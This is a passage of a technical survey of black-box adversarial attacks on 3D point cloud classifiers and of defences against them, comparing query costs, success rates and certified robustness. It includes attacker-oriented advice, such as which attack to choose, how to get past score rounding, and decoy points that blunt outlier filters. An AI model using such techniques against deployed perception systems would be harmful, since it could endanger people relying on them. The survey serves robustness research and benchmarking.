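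Transfer attacks send no queries while crafting the cloud. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) needs full access to a surrogate but no information about the target. Ordinary gradient attacks often exploit quirks of the surrogate that other networks don't share. To avoid this, the method uses gradients to measure how much each feature in an intermediate layer contributes to the decision. It then gives the most important features the most weight in the attack's loss, in the hope that different networks rely on similar features. The attack takes up to 200 optimisation steps and also penalises the Chamfer distance.

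This attack moves each point only perpendicular to the surface, the direction that the shape-invariant attack rules out. Its caps on movement are 0.18 and 0.45, so the changes can be noticeable even though it makes no queries.

A transfer attack relies more on the surrogate than the shape-invariant attack does, where a misleading surrogate wastes queries but the target's scores correct the mistake. Without that correction, the attacker learns of a failure only by sending the finished cloud to the target. Experiments also tend to train the surrogate and the target on the same ModelNet40 objects. An attacker facing a commercial system might not know its classes, let alone have its training data, so success rates measured this way are probably optimistic.

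Papers sometimes differ on what access these attacks require. Liu and colleagues list NoPain as a white-box attack that uses the classifier's weights and scores, although its title includes the term "no-box". The label depends on whether the attacker needs the weights of the target or those of a surrogate, which are much easier to obtain.

*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a black-box success rate of about 90%. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic shapes by removing the noise in small steps. The method encodes a cloud from another class, uses the code to guide the model as it generates new points, and adds those points to the original cloud. A penalty on distance keeps the result close to the original shape.

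This method requires a trained diffusion model and example clouds from other classes, but it is unclear whether it also requires queries. The attacker has only limited access to the target's parameters and outputs, and the method aims to fool unseen classifiers, which suggests a transfer attack. But the paper also describes a "query update module" that makes the added points more effective, and a distance loss that serves to "conduct query attacks". If those queries go to the target, the 90% result belongs with the query-based attacks, but the number of queries is missing.

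## Query costs and success rates side by side

The query counts reported for different attacks often measure different things, so an attack listed at 30 queries may not be more efficient than one listed at 1,100. Wicker and Kwiatkowska give only times in seconds for ISO, so anyone comparing it with other attacks has to work out its query count from the algorithm.

### ISO's cost in queries

In black-box ISO, each ranking takes one query per remaining point, plus one at the start for the unaltered cloud. Each attempt to delete or restore a point takes another query.

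The table shows the number of queries needed to delete 32 of 2,048 points, as in Wicker and Kwiatkowska's example of the person and the plant, assuming ISO keeps every deletion it tries.

| New ranking | Ranking | Deleting | Restoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the old one runs out | 2,049 | 32 | 32 | 2,113 |
| After every 8 deletions | 8,145 | 32 | 32 | 8,209 |
| After every deletion | 65,041 | 0 | 32 | 65,073 |

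In the bottom row, deleting a point requires no extra queries because each ranking already measures the effect of the next deletion. The rankings take 2,048 + 2,047 + … + 2,017 queries, plus one for the full cloud.

The printed algorithm follows the top row. A PointNet ranking usually holds 450 to 500 critical points, so 32 deletions rarely use them all up. Even if ISO tried 500 candidates and rejected all but 32, the total would be only 2,581 queries.

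Ranking again after every deletion takes 31 times as many queries. It would probably reduce the number of points deleted, but the number of queries grows quickly. Deleting half of the cloud would take about 1.6 million queries, while the printed algorithm would take about 6,800 if each ranking held 475 points.

### What the timings imply

Converting running times into query counts is risky because networks differ so much in speed. In Huang and colleagues' tests, SimBA took about 164 milliseconds per query against PointNet++ and 5 against PAConv.

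Wicker and Kwiatkowska's random deletion test provides a better way to estimate query counts from running time, since it presumably ran on the same hardware and used one query per deleted point. Judging by their accuracy figures on KITTI, it removed about 90% of a cloud, on average, before a correct label changed, which took 3.54 seconds. At the same speed, black-box ISO could make about six queries per point in the cloud in its 24.28 seconds.

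That estimate is too high if PointNet runs faster on smaller clouds, because random deletion spends much of its time on clouds with few points left. If the time per query is proportional to the number of points, the estimate falls to between three and four queries per point. For a cloud of 2,048 points, the full range is roughly 7,000 to 13,000 queries.

The accuracy figures also imply that ISO deleted about 40% of the average KITTI cloud. Under the same assumptions, the printed algorithm would need about 2.6 queries per point to delete that many, and re-ranking the points after every deletion would need nearly 700. The timings therefore fit an attack that re-ranked the points only occasionally. Rejected deletions and other computation could account for the remaining difference.

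VoxNet's grid always has the same size, so its timings are easier to convert into query counts. Black-box ISO's running time allowed about 1.5 queries per filled cell, enough to test each one once and then make the deletions and restorations.

### The attacks in one table

The rows below use ModelNet40 except ISO's, which uses KITTI, and the last, whose test set is unclear. "Derived" means the number follows from an attack's settings or timings. All attacks are untargeted except Liu and colleagues', which they describe as targeted.

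| Attack | Access | Change and point budget | Target | Result | Queries per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker and Kwiatkowska, ISO | Scores | Delete up to 25% | PointNet | Accuracy 49.5%, from 73.0% | Derived: 3–6 per point, with no 25% limit |
| *InfoCons*, LIME3D | Scores | Delete 500 | DGCNN | Accuracy 67.99% | Reported: 100 |
| *InfoCons*, LIME3D | Scores | Delete 500 | DGCNN | Accuracy 45.22% | Reported: 1,000 |
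| Naderi and colleagues, formula | Surrogates only | Delete 200 | PointNet | Accuracy 61.9% | Reported: 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, DE | Scores | Move 1 | PointNet | Success 32.67% | Derived: up to 1,100 |
| Zhao and colleagues, DE | Scores | Move 10 | PointNet | Success 63.36% | Derived: up to 1,100 |
| Zhao and colleagues, DE | Scores | Move 150 | PointNet | Success 89.10% | Derived: up to 1,100 |
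| Sun and colleagues, evolution | Scores | Move all, up to 0.05 per coordinate | Adversarially trained PointNet | Accuracy 53.4% | Reported limit: 2,000; derived from appendix: 64,000 |
| Sun and colleagues, NES | Scores | Same | Same | Accuracy 67.1% | Reported limit: 2,000 |
| Sun and colleagues, SPSA | Scores | Same | Same | Accuracy 69.2% | Reported limit: 2,000 |
| SimBA | Scores | Move any number, steps of 0.32 | PointNet++ | Success 94.9% | Reported mean: 683.8 |
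| Huang and colleagues, shape-invariant | Scores and surrogate | Same | PointNet++ | Success 95.8% | Reported mean: 417.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, shape-invariant | Scores and surrogate | Same | PointNet | Success 99.9% | Reported mean: 29.9 |
| *3DHacker* | Labels | Move all | PointNet | Success 100% | Derived: over 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Labels | Move all | PointNet | Success 100% | Reported mean: 2,405 |
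| *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* | Unclear | Add points, budget unclear | Unseen classifiers | Success about 90% | Unknown |

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same experiment. SimBA and the shape-invariant attack targeted the same PointNet++ with the same step size, and the three DE rows differ only in their point budget. The NES and SPSA rows are comparable with each other, but evolution is comparable with them only if its limit really was 2,000 queries.

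Comparisons between papers are much less reliable, even when the dataset and the name of the network match. Zheng and colleagues' saliency attack reduced PointNet's accuracy to 44.3% after 200 deletions in their own test, but to about 33% in Naderi and colleagues' test. *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022), another version of Naderi and colleagues' paper, reports that the retest updated the ranking after every 10 deletions instead of every five. Less frequent updates should have made the attack weaker, so the larger drop in accuracy probably came from differences in the trained networks or the code.

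Several other differences can change the results even more:

- **Training.** A white-box attack with a cap of 0.05 left an ordinary PointNet with 1.3% accuracy in Sun and colleagues' tests, and an adversarially trained one with 16.1%. Their evolution row therefore can't be compared with Zhao and colleagues' DE rows.
- **Number of points.** A full ISO ranking takes twice as many queries on 2,048 points as on 1,024. Sampling more points also leaves more substitutes for each deleted one.
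- **Step size.** Huang and colleagues prove that T steps of length ε change a cloud by an l2 distance of at most √T × ε. At a step of 0.08 instead of 0.32, an attack can take 16 times as many steps before it reaches the same limit.
- **Stopping rule.** The shape-invariant attack stops at the first wrong label, but Liu and colleagues' attack goes on to make the change smaller, so its mean of 2,405 isn't the cost of a first success.
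- **Surrogates.** The query count leaves out the work of training a surrogate and computing its gradients.
- **Measure of success.** Some rows give accuracy under attack and others give success rates, which aren't interchangeable.

Given these caveats, only very large differences are likely to be meaningful. On PointNet, the shape-invariant attack moved about nine points per cloud and nearly always succeeded, using a mean of 29.9 queries. DE could move 10 points and use up to 1,100 queries, but it succeeded on only 63% of clouds. The surrogate explains some of this difference, but plain SimBA also needed only 73 to 120 queries on three newer networks. Zhao and colleagues' version of DE probably used scores inefficiently, though better tuning might improve it greatly.

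### How failures distort the mean

Suppose two attacks each have a limit of 2,000 queries per cloud and run on the same 100 clouds. Attack A succeeds on 80 clouds after 100 queries each and fails on the other 20 after 2,000 each. Attack B succeeds on all 100, using 150 queries on each of the 80 clouds where A succeeded and 800 on each of the 20 where A failed.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
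| Success rate | 80% | 100% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 100 | 280 |
| Mean queries, all clouds | 480 | 280 |
| Total queries per success | 600 | 280 |

A uses more queries than B and fools the classifier on fewer clouds, but leaving out failures makes B appear to need almost three times as many queries as A. This is because A's mean then covers only the easy clouds, while B's also includes the hard ones that A failed on.

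Including failures only partly solves the problem, because the mean then depends on the query limit. If the limit were 10,000 and A still failed on the same 20 clouds, its mean would rise from 480 to 2,080 even if its results on the other 80 stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the weights for mixing two clouds. Random choice averaged 10,540 queries with 86.4% success, a grid search averaged 7,812 with 93.1%, and their learned weights averaged 2,405 with 100%. They define the average as the queries needed to reach 100% success or the maximum iteration limit, which suggests that it includes failed attacks. Some of the difference in queries may therefore come from the failures.

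Clouds that the classifier gets wrong before the attack lower the mean query count, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label finishes them after one query. If 11% of Huang and colleagues' clouds were misclassified from the start, their mean of 29.9 queries on PointNet would correspond to about 33 for the clouds that needed an attack. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using only correctly classified clouds.

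### When each attack is the cheaper choice

An attacker who sees the classifier's scores, has a surrogate model and can move points freely should probably start with the shape-invariant attack. Without a surrogate, SimBA is the simplest option.

DE makes more sense when the attacker can disturb only one or two points and has no gradients. The attacker can still save queries by first trying a cloud with one point perturbed using a surrogate model. If this works 33.5% of the time, the rate Zhao and colleagues found against DGCNN, and DE always uses its full 1,100 queries when it doesn't, the expected total would be 1 + 0.665 × 1,100, or about 733 queries.

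If the attacker can only remove points, the choice of attack depends on how many deletions are acceptable. ISO suits an attacker who wants to delete as few points as possible and can make at least a couple of thousand queries on a 2,048-point cloud. If deleting 200 points is acceptable, Naderi and colleagues' formula with regular label checks needs at most 40 queries. LIME3D needs fewer queries than ISO and more than the formula, but its published results are for 500 deletions.

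When the attacker sees only labels, Liu and colleagues' attack uses the fewest queries of the searches in the table, and 500 may be enough for most clouds.

The number of times an attack must wait for answers can matter more than its total number of queries. SimBA needs each answer before it can decide what to keep, so 30 queries can mean up to 30 rounds of waiting. DE can send all 100 trials of a round at once and finish in 11 rounds, and ISO can send a whole ranking at once. If a service is slow but accepts many simultaneous requests, DE may finish sooner than a search that uses fewer queries. But Liu and colleagues note that commercial services often limit request rates or monitor for unusual activity, which favours attacks that use fewer queries.

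### The missing benchmark

No published benchmark appears to have run evolutionary and point-dropping attacks under the same query limit. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* comes closest, running attacks that move, add and delete points on the same models. One version of its model classified 75.89% of unaltered clouds correctly, 63.41% after an attack that moved points, 61.59% after one that deleted 200 and 52.84% after one that added points. But these were white-box attacks, so the results can't show which type uses queries most efficiently.

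Other comparisons cover only some types of attack. Sun and colleagues include evolutionary search but no point-dropping attack. In *Eidos*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compare their method with three attacks that all move points, and they measure efficiency in computation time.

How researchers classify attacks may have contributed to this gap. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* divides black-box attacks into query-based and transfer-based ones, but names only Huang and colleagues' method as query-based. *NoPain* divides them into transfer-based and boundary-based attacks, and neither category clearly fits ISO or DE.

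### A fair test

A fair test would run every attack on the same trained networks and the same correctly classified clouds. The networks should include PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, each in ordinary and adversarially trained versions. The 1,000 clouds used by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues would be a reasonable sample, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a success rate near 50%, compared with about 6 points for 250 clouds.

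The test would need separate rankings for attackers with access to scores, to scores and a surrogate model, or to labels only. Each attack should be tuned with the same number of queries, on clouds not used in the final test. The test would also need two baselines, moving points at random and deleting points at random, with as many attempts as the real attacks.

Comparing attacks that move points with attacks that delete them requires a common budget, and the most natural one is the number of points changed. Against PointNet, moving a point exactly onto another has the same effect as deleting it. If 1,024 points lie at random on a sphere of radius one, the nearest neighbour is about 0.055 away on average, so even a fairly strict cap on movement would allow many such deletions. The two aren't exactly equivalent against DGCNN, because duplicate points still count among a point's nearest neighbours.

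Every query should count, including those used to rank points, restore them or check the final label. The main result should be a curve showing the share of clouds fooled within 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 queries, for budgets such as 1, 10, 32 and 100 points. Failures need no special treatment, because a cloud that an attack never fools doesn't add to the curve. For attacks that keep improving a cloud after the first success, the results should also include how far the points have moved at each query limit.

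For one point budget, six attacks on 1,000 clouds would take at most 60 million queries per network. At the 2.21 milliseconds per cloud that Sun and colleagues measured for PointNet, these queries would take about 37 hours on one graphics card. PointNet++ would take about 114 days at the speed of Huang and colleagues' SimBA test. Processing clouds in batches and stopping each attack once it succeeds should cut this considerably.

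## What defences do to success rates and query costs

The shape-invariant attack needed a mean of 29.9 queries to fool an ordinary PointNet. When a simple filter removed outlying points before classification, the attack needed a mean of 638.9 queries and failed more often. Besides filtering the input, defences can change the network, restrict what the attacker can see, or take a vote over many small parts of the cloud.

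### Removing outliers

Statistical outlier removal deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. In the version of Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, dᵢ is the average distance from point i to its 10 nearest neighbours, and the filter deletes the point if

dᵢ > mean(d) + standard deviation(d)

If the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.01, for example, any point with dᵢ above 0.06 goes.

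They tested three defences against white-box attacks on a PointNet trained on 16 easily distinguished ModelNet40 classes. The table shows error rates among clouds that the undefended network had classified correctly, so the first row shows how much each defence reduces clean accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier removal | Removing 100 salient points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
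| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Iterative gradient | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Iterative gradient, same distance for every point | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| One salient point per step | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

Outlier removal worked best but reduced accuracy on clean clouds the most. Its error rate was lower on clouds with a few displaced points (0.5%) than on unattacked clouds (2.6%), probably because distant points inflate the mean and standard deviation, which raises the filter's threshold. In the example above, ten points with a dᵢ of 0.5 in a cloud of 1,024 would raise the threshold from 0.06 to about 0.10, so the filter would delete those ten and keep nearly all the genuine points. An attacker could exploit this by placing a few decoy points far away so that the filter misses less obvious changes.

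The filter can't restore deleted points, and it has nothing to remove after a deletion attack because every surviving point is still on the object. *Beyond Defenses* describes DUP-Net, a 2019 defence that adds a network to upsample the filtered cloud to its original size. This gives only limited protection. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) quotes DUP-Net's accuracy on ModelNet40 under a deletion attack as 76.1% after 50 deletions, 67.7% after 100 and 57.7% after 150. New points generated from the surviving ones can fill thin patches, but they probably can't rebuild a part that is completely missing.

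Attacks that keep points near the surface also get past the filter. In Huang and colleagues' white-box tests on PointNet, outlier removal cut the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' attack from 99.9% to 12.0%, but that of the shape-invariant attack only from 99.8% to 97.4%. DUP-Net cut them to 12.3% and 95.8%, respectively.

An attacker with access to gradients can also design the attack to account for the filter, and Liu, Jia and Gong cite a 2020 attack that does so and often succeeds against DUP-Net. A query-based attack adapts to the filter to some extent automatically, because each query passes through the filter as well as the network. If the filter deletes a moved point, the score barely changes or moves the wrong way, and the attack usually discards the move. These discarded moves use up queries, but the attacker doesn't need to know that the defence exists.

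Two transfer attacks from July 2025 move neighbouring points together, which leaves few isolated points for a filter to detect. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* changes a description of the shape based on its internal skeleton, and *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* bends the object using a coarse cage around it.

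### Removing the farthest points

Zhao and colleagues tested a cruder filter against their nudge attack. It centres the cloud and deletes a fixed number of the points farthest from the centre. They call it a strawman because it assumes nothing about the attack.

The test used PointNet on ModelNet10 and the gradient version of the attack, according to the paper's list of attack settings; the section on the defence refers only to "nudge attacks". The filter reduced the attack's success rate from 37.69% to around 20% when the attack could move 10 points, and from 82.31% to around 70% when it could move 150. Deleting more points added less and less protection and further reduced accuracy on clean clouds, though the paper's text gives no figure for that loss. The filter always deletes its quota of points, even from a clean cloud, so it would presumably remove the nose, tail and wingtips of a clean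 aeroplane first.

The evolutionary version would probably do better against the filter if it queried the defended classifier. The filter would remove any point placed too far out, so candidates with such points would score badly and the pool would shift towards positions the filter keeps. However, 10 rounds might be too few for it to shift far enough.

### Random dropping

A classifier can also delete a random 30% or 50% of the points before each prediction. This removes some of the attacker's changes. More importantly for a query-based attack, the same cloud can get a different score each time the attacker submits it.

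SimBA and the shape-invariant attack handle noisy scores badly because they compare each new score with a single recorded one. Suppose the true class's probability averages 0.80 and varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.05. A useless change happens to score 0.72, so the attack keeps it and records 0.72. The next change lowers the average to 0.77, but its score has only about a one in six chance of falling below 0.72, so the attack will probably reject it.

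The attacker can compensate by repeating each query and averaging the results. Detecting a fall of 0.02 at two standard errors takes about 50 queries for each cloud compared. ISO would need the most extra queries, because it compares so many clouds. One ranking of a 1,024-point cloud would take about 51,000 queries instead of 1,025.

Huang and colleagues ran their black-box attack against random dropping and outlier removal, with these results:

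| Target | Defence | Success | Mean queries | Estimated queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | None | 99.9% | 29.9 | 28 |
| PointNet | Drop 30% | 96.9% | 150.9 | 90 |
| PointNet | Drop 50% | 93.6% | 260.1 | 138 |
| PointNet | Outlier removal | 89.7% | 638.9 | 477 |
| PAConv | None | 100.0% | 53.9 | 54 |
| PAConv | Drop 30% | 75.4% | 651.6 | 196 |
| PAConv | Drop 50% | 84.4% | 466.1 | 174 |
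| PAConv | Outlier removal | 49.2% | 1,187.6 | 298 |
| SimpleView | None | 100.0% | 101.6 | 102 |
| SimpleView | Drop 30% | 51.1% | 1,090.6 | 173 |
| SimpleView | Drop 50% | 63.7% | 850.0 | 167 |
| SimpleView | Outlier removal | 93.3% | 576.0 | 470 |

The last column is an estimate that doesn't appear in the paper. It assumes that every failed attack tries all 1,024 points and uses 2,049 queries, and it removes those failures from the mean. On this estimate, most of the large increase in PAConv's mean query count under outlier removal comes from failed attacks, and a successful attack takes about 300 queries. On PointNet, successful attacks need about 17 times as many queries with the filter, but relatively few attacks fail.

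PAConv and SimpleView were easier to attack when the defence dropped 50% of the points than when it dropped 30%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the defence, because both networks make more mistakes even without an attack when more points are missing. They don't report the clean accuracy of the defended networks, so it's impossible to tell how many of the attack's successes were errors caused by the defence.

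Repeated queries make this worse. If a classifier that draws a new random sample for each query mislabels a harmless cloud 1% of the time, 150 queries have a 78% chance of producing at least one wrong label. An attack that stops at the first wrong label would count that as a success, even though the classifier labels the cloud correctly 99% of the time. A better test would resubmit each finished cloud, perhaps 100 times, and report how often the classifier mislabels it.

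Liu and colleagues, who designed the label-only attack that averages 2,405 queries on PointNet, compared it with the shape-invariant attack and *3DHacker* on defended networks. These are the success rates on PointNet:

| Defence | Shape-invariant | *3DHacker* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 30% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Drop 50% | 93.6% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Outlier removal | 89.7% | 90.4% | 93.8% |
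| Lattice Point Classifier | 82.1% | 84.5% | 89.2% |
| UPP (denoising) | 70.4% | 80.2% | 88.1% |
| N2S3D (denoising) | 65.8% | 78.4% | 91.2% |

The first three figures for the shape-invariant attack are identical to those of Huang and colleagues, so they are probably copied and shouldn't count as a replication. For PAConv under outlier removal, however, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 94.4% for the attack, while Huang and colleagues report 49.2%. The filter's settings or the trained networks may have differed, but until someone explains the gap, the 49.2% is weak evidence that outlier removal protects PAConv.

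It is also strange that the label-only attacks ever failed against a fixed filter. They keep the cloud misclassified throughout the search, so nearly all should have succeeded if they had queried the defended classifier. Perhaps the clouds were made by attacking the undefended network and then passed through the defence. That would be an easier test for the defence, and it would not show how many queries are needed to attack the defended classifier. The comparison does not report query counts.

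### Changing the network

Liu, Yu and Su did adversarial training with clouds altered by a one-step gradient attack. This halved the error rate from the iterative version of the same attack, but the error rate from the variant that moves every point the same distance fell only from 64.5% to 59.1%. In white-box tests by Huang and colleagues, the shape-invariant attack still succeeded on 90.0% of clouds against an adversarially trained PointNet, its lowest success rate against the three defences they tried.

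The main evidence on query-based attacks is the earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues. Evolutionary search still fooled an adversarially trained PointNet on many clouds, though on fewer when the network used DeepSym pooling. The attacker learns as much from each query as before, because adversarial training doesn't add noise or hide anything, but has to find a larger or better-chosen change.

Training on one kind of attack may leave a network exposed to others. *3D-ANC* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier defences in general, and instead tries to keep the classes well separated in the network's feature space, so that a small change to a cloud is less likely to change its predicted class. *APC* trains on several types of attack at once. It puts a small network in front of the classifier that applies a corrective displacement to every incoming point, and reports robustness both to the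 attacks used in training and to others. The displacement can move a shifted point back but can't restore a deleted one, so against point dropping the module can at most rearrange the points that remain.

### Hiding or rounding the scores

Returning only the label stops ISO, DE, SimBA and the shape-invariant attack from working as designed. This doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but it withholds confidence scores from customers who need them. Huang and colleagues suggest that self-driving systems could be protected by keeping their outputs from leaking.

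Label-only attacks have since made hiding a classifier's scores a much weaker defence. Against PointNet, an attacker who sees only labels needs about 80 times as many queries on average as one who sees scores. That average overstates the protection, because 500 queries are enough for most clouds. The increase would matter most for a service that limits each customer to a few hundred queries.

Rounding the returned probabilities is a compromise, but it can block an attack completely at first. If the true class has a probability of 0.99996 and the service rounds to two decimal places, the attacker sees 1.00 until the combined probability of all the other classes has risen from 0.004% to more than 0.5%, a 125-fold increase. Until then, SimBA and the shape-invariant attack reject every change because the rounded score never falls, and ISO's first pass finds no critical points.

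An attacker can get past score rounding by changing several points at once until the displayed score moves, or by starting from a cloud that already fools a surrogate. After that, scores with two decimal places are probably precise enough for an attack with large steps. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested rounded scores, so the number of extra queries is unknown.

### Certified defences

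The defences described so far might all fail against a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the prediction, however many queries the attacker makes.

*PointGuard* was the first defence with provable guarantees against added, deleted and moved points. It draws many random samples of k points from the cloud, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If k is small and the attacker has changed only a few points, most samples contain none of the changed points.

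To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose the attacker moves r of the n points. The share of possible samples that contain at least one moved point is

q = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The other samples are the same in both clouds, so they get the same labels. Let p₁ be the share of samples that vote for the winning class and p₂ the share that vote for the runner-up. In the worst case every affected sample switches from the winner to the runner-up, which lowers p₁ by q and raises p₂ by q. The result therefore can't change if

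p₁ − p₂ > 2q

Deletion is less dangerous because it removes the affected samples instead of changing their votes. The top class may lose votes, but the runner-up gains none, so the condition becomes p₁ − p₂ > q.

For a 2,048-point cloud and samples of 16 points, moving 30 points affects about 21% of the samples. If the winning label leads by 50 percentage points, moving any 36 points or deleting any 86 will not change it.

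There are far too many possible samples to classify them all, so Liu, Jia and Gong draw 10,000 and use them to calculate conservative bounds on p₁ and p₂. For each guarantee, the chance that these bounds are wrong is at most 1 in 10,000. The defence takes a lot of computation because the network runs 10,000 times for every query, though each run processes only 16 points. The network also has to be trained on small samples to classify them well.

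Certified accuracy is the share of test clouds whose correct label the defence can guarantee at a given budget. On ModelNet40, *PointGuard* achieved 69.7% for 30 moved points, a budget at which an attack reduced the undefended PointNet to 0%. For deletion it achieved 73.4% at 50 points, 64.3% at 100 and 53.5% at 150. These deletion figures are only about 3 to 4 percentage points below DUP-Net's accuracies at the same budgets, and DUP-Net's accuracies were measured against one particular attack. On clean clouds, *PointGuard* was slightly less accurate than the undefended network. A smaller k extends the guarantee to more changed points but lowers clean accuracy further.

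#### Fixed groups instead of random samples

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the randomness. It uses a hash of each point's coordinates to assign the point to one of 400 groups, then classifies each group separately and takes a majority vote. Adding or deleting a point affects only one group, and moving a point affects at most two, the one it leaves and the one it joins.

Each affected group can cut the winner's lead by two votes, by switching its vote from the winner to the runner-up. If 300 groups vote "chair", 60 vote "sofa" and ties go to "chair", the lead is 240 votes, so the prediction stays "chair" after up to 120 deletions or 60 moves. The guarantee holds with certainty, and classifying a cloud takes at most about half a second.

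On ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, *PointCert* had a certified accuracy of 79% when an attacker could add, delete or move any 50 points. *PointGuard* scored 0%, but the sample size used made a higher score impossible. Zhang and colleagues chose samples of 256 points for *PointGuard* so that both defences would have similar accuracy without an attack. At that size, 50 moved points affect about 73% of samples, so the proof would need the winning class to lead by 146 percentage points, and even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 100.

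Both defences protect against changes to a limited number of points, however far those points move. This suits nudge attacks, ISO's smaller deletions and the shape-invariant attack on PointNet, which moves about nine points. It gives no protection against the label-only attacks, which shift every point slightly. In *PointCert*, even a tiny shift gives a point a new hash, so moving the whole cloud slightly could reshuffle the points in all 400 groups.

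#### Small movements of every point

Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, try to cover that case. They apply the graph Fourier transform, which *3DHacker* uses for attack, and draw 32 overlapping groups of 128 points according to which frequency dominates at each point. The classifier labels each group, and the most common label becomes the prediction. On ModelNet40, this prediction is guaranteed not to change for a total l2 distance of up to about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the cloud. The label-only attack of Liu and colleagues had a mean l2 distance of 0.81 on PointNet, so typical attacks are well outside the guarantee.

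The argument also seems to have a gap between its limit on how many points can change groups and its conclusion that the other groups keep their votes. When every point moves, a group with the same members still has new coordinates, and the network might label it differently. In *PointCert* an unaffected group is exactly the same as before, so this problem doesn't arise. Without a further assumption about the network, the 0.12 is hard to accept as a guarantee.

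The defence held up in practice against gradient attacks. At an l2 distance of 1.25, PointNet's accuracy under one attack was 78.9% with this defence and 74.8% with DUP-Net. Under another attack at the same distance, it was 69.4% and 68.9%, respectively.

### Point dropping against defended classifiers

Researchers have tested defences much less against query-based deletion than against attacks that move points. Liu, Jia and Gong used Wicker and Kwiatkowska's deletion attack only on the undefended classifier. That classifier's accuracy under the attack was sometimes higher than *PointGuard*'s certified accuracy, and they conclude that existing deletion attacks are too weak. The comparison isn't enough to show this, because certified accuracy is guaranteed against any attack, while the classifier's accuracy was measured against only one.

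Zhang and colleagues adapted attacks to voting defences, looking for points whose deletion would raise the loss across many groups at once. For the same number of changed points, every method they tested kept much higher accuracy under deletion than under the other attacks. When thousands of the 10,000 points were deleted, *PointGuard* did better than *PointCert*, whose groups had become too small to classify well.

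Neither experiment counts queries. A black-box ISO attack on a voting classifier would be even harder if the service returned only the winning label or rounded the vote shares. In *PointCert*, deleting one point changes at most one of 400 votes, which is a share of 0.0025, and rounding to two decimal places would often hide that change.
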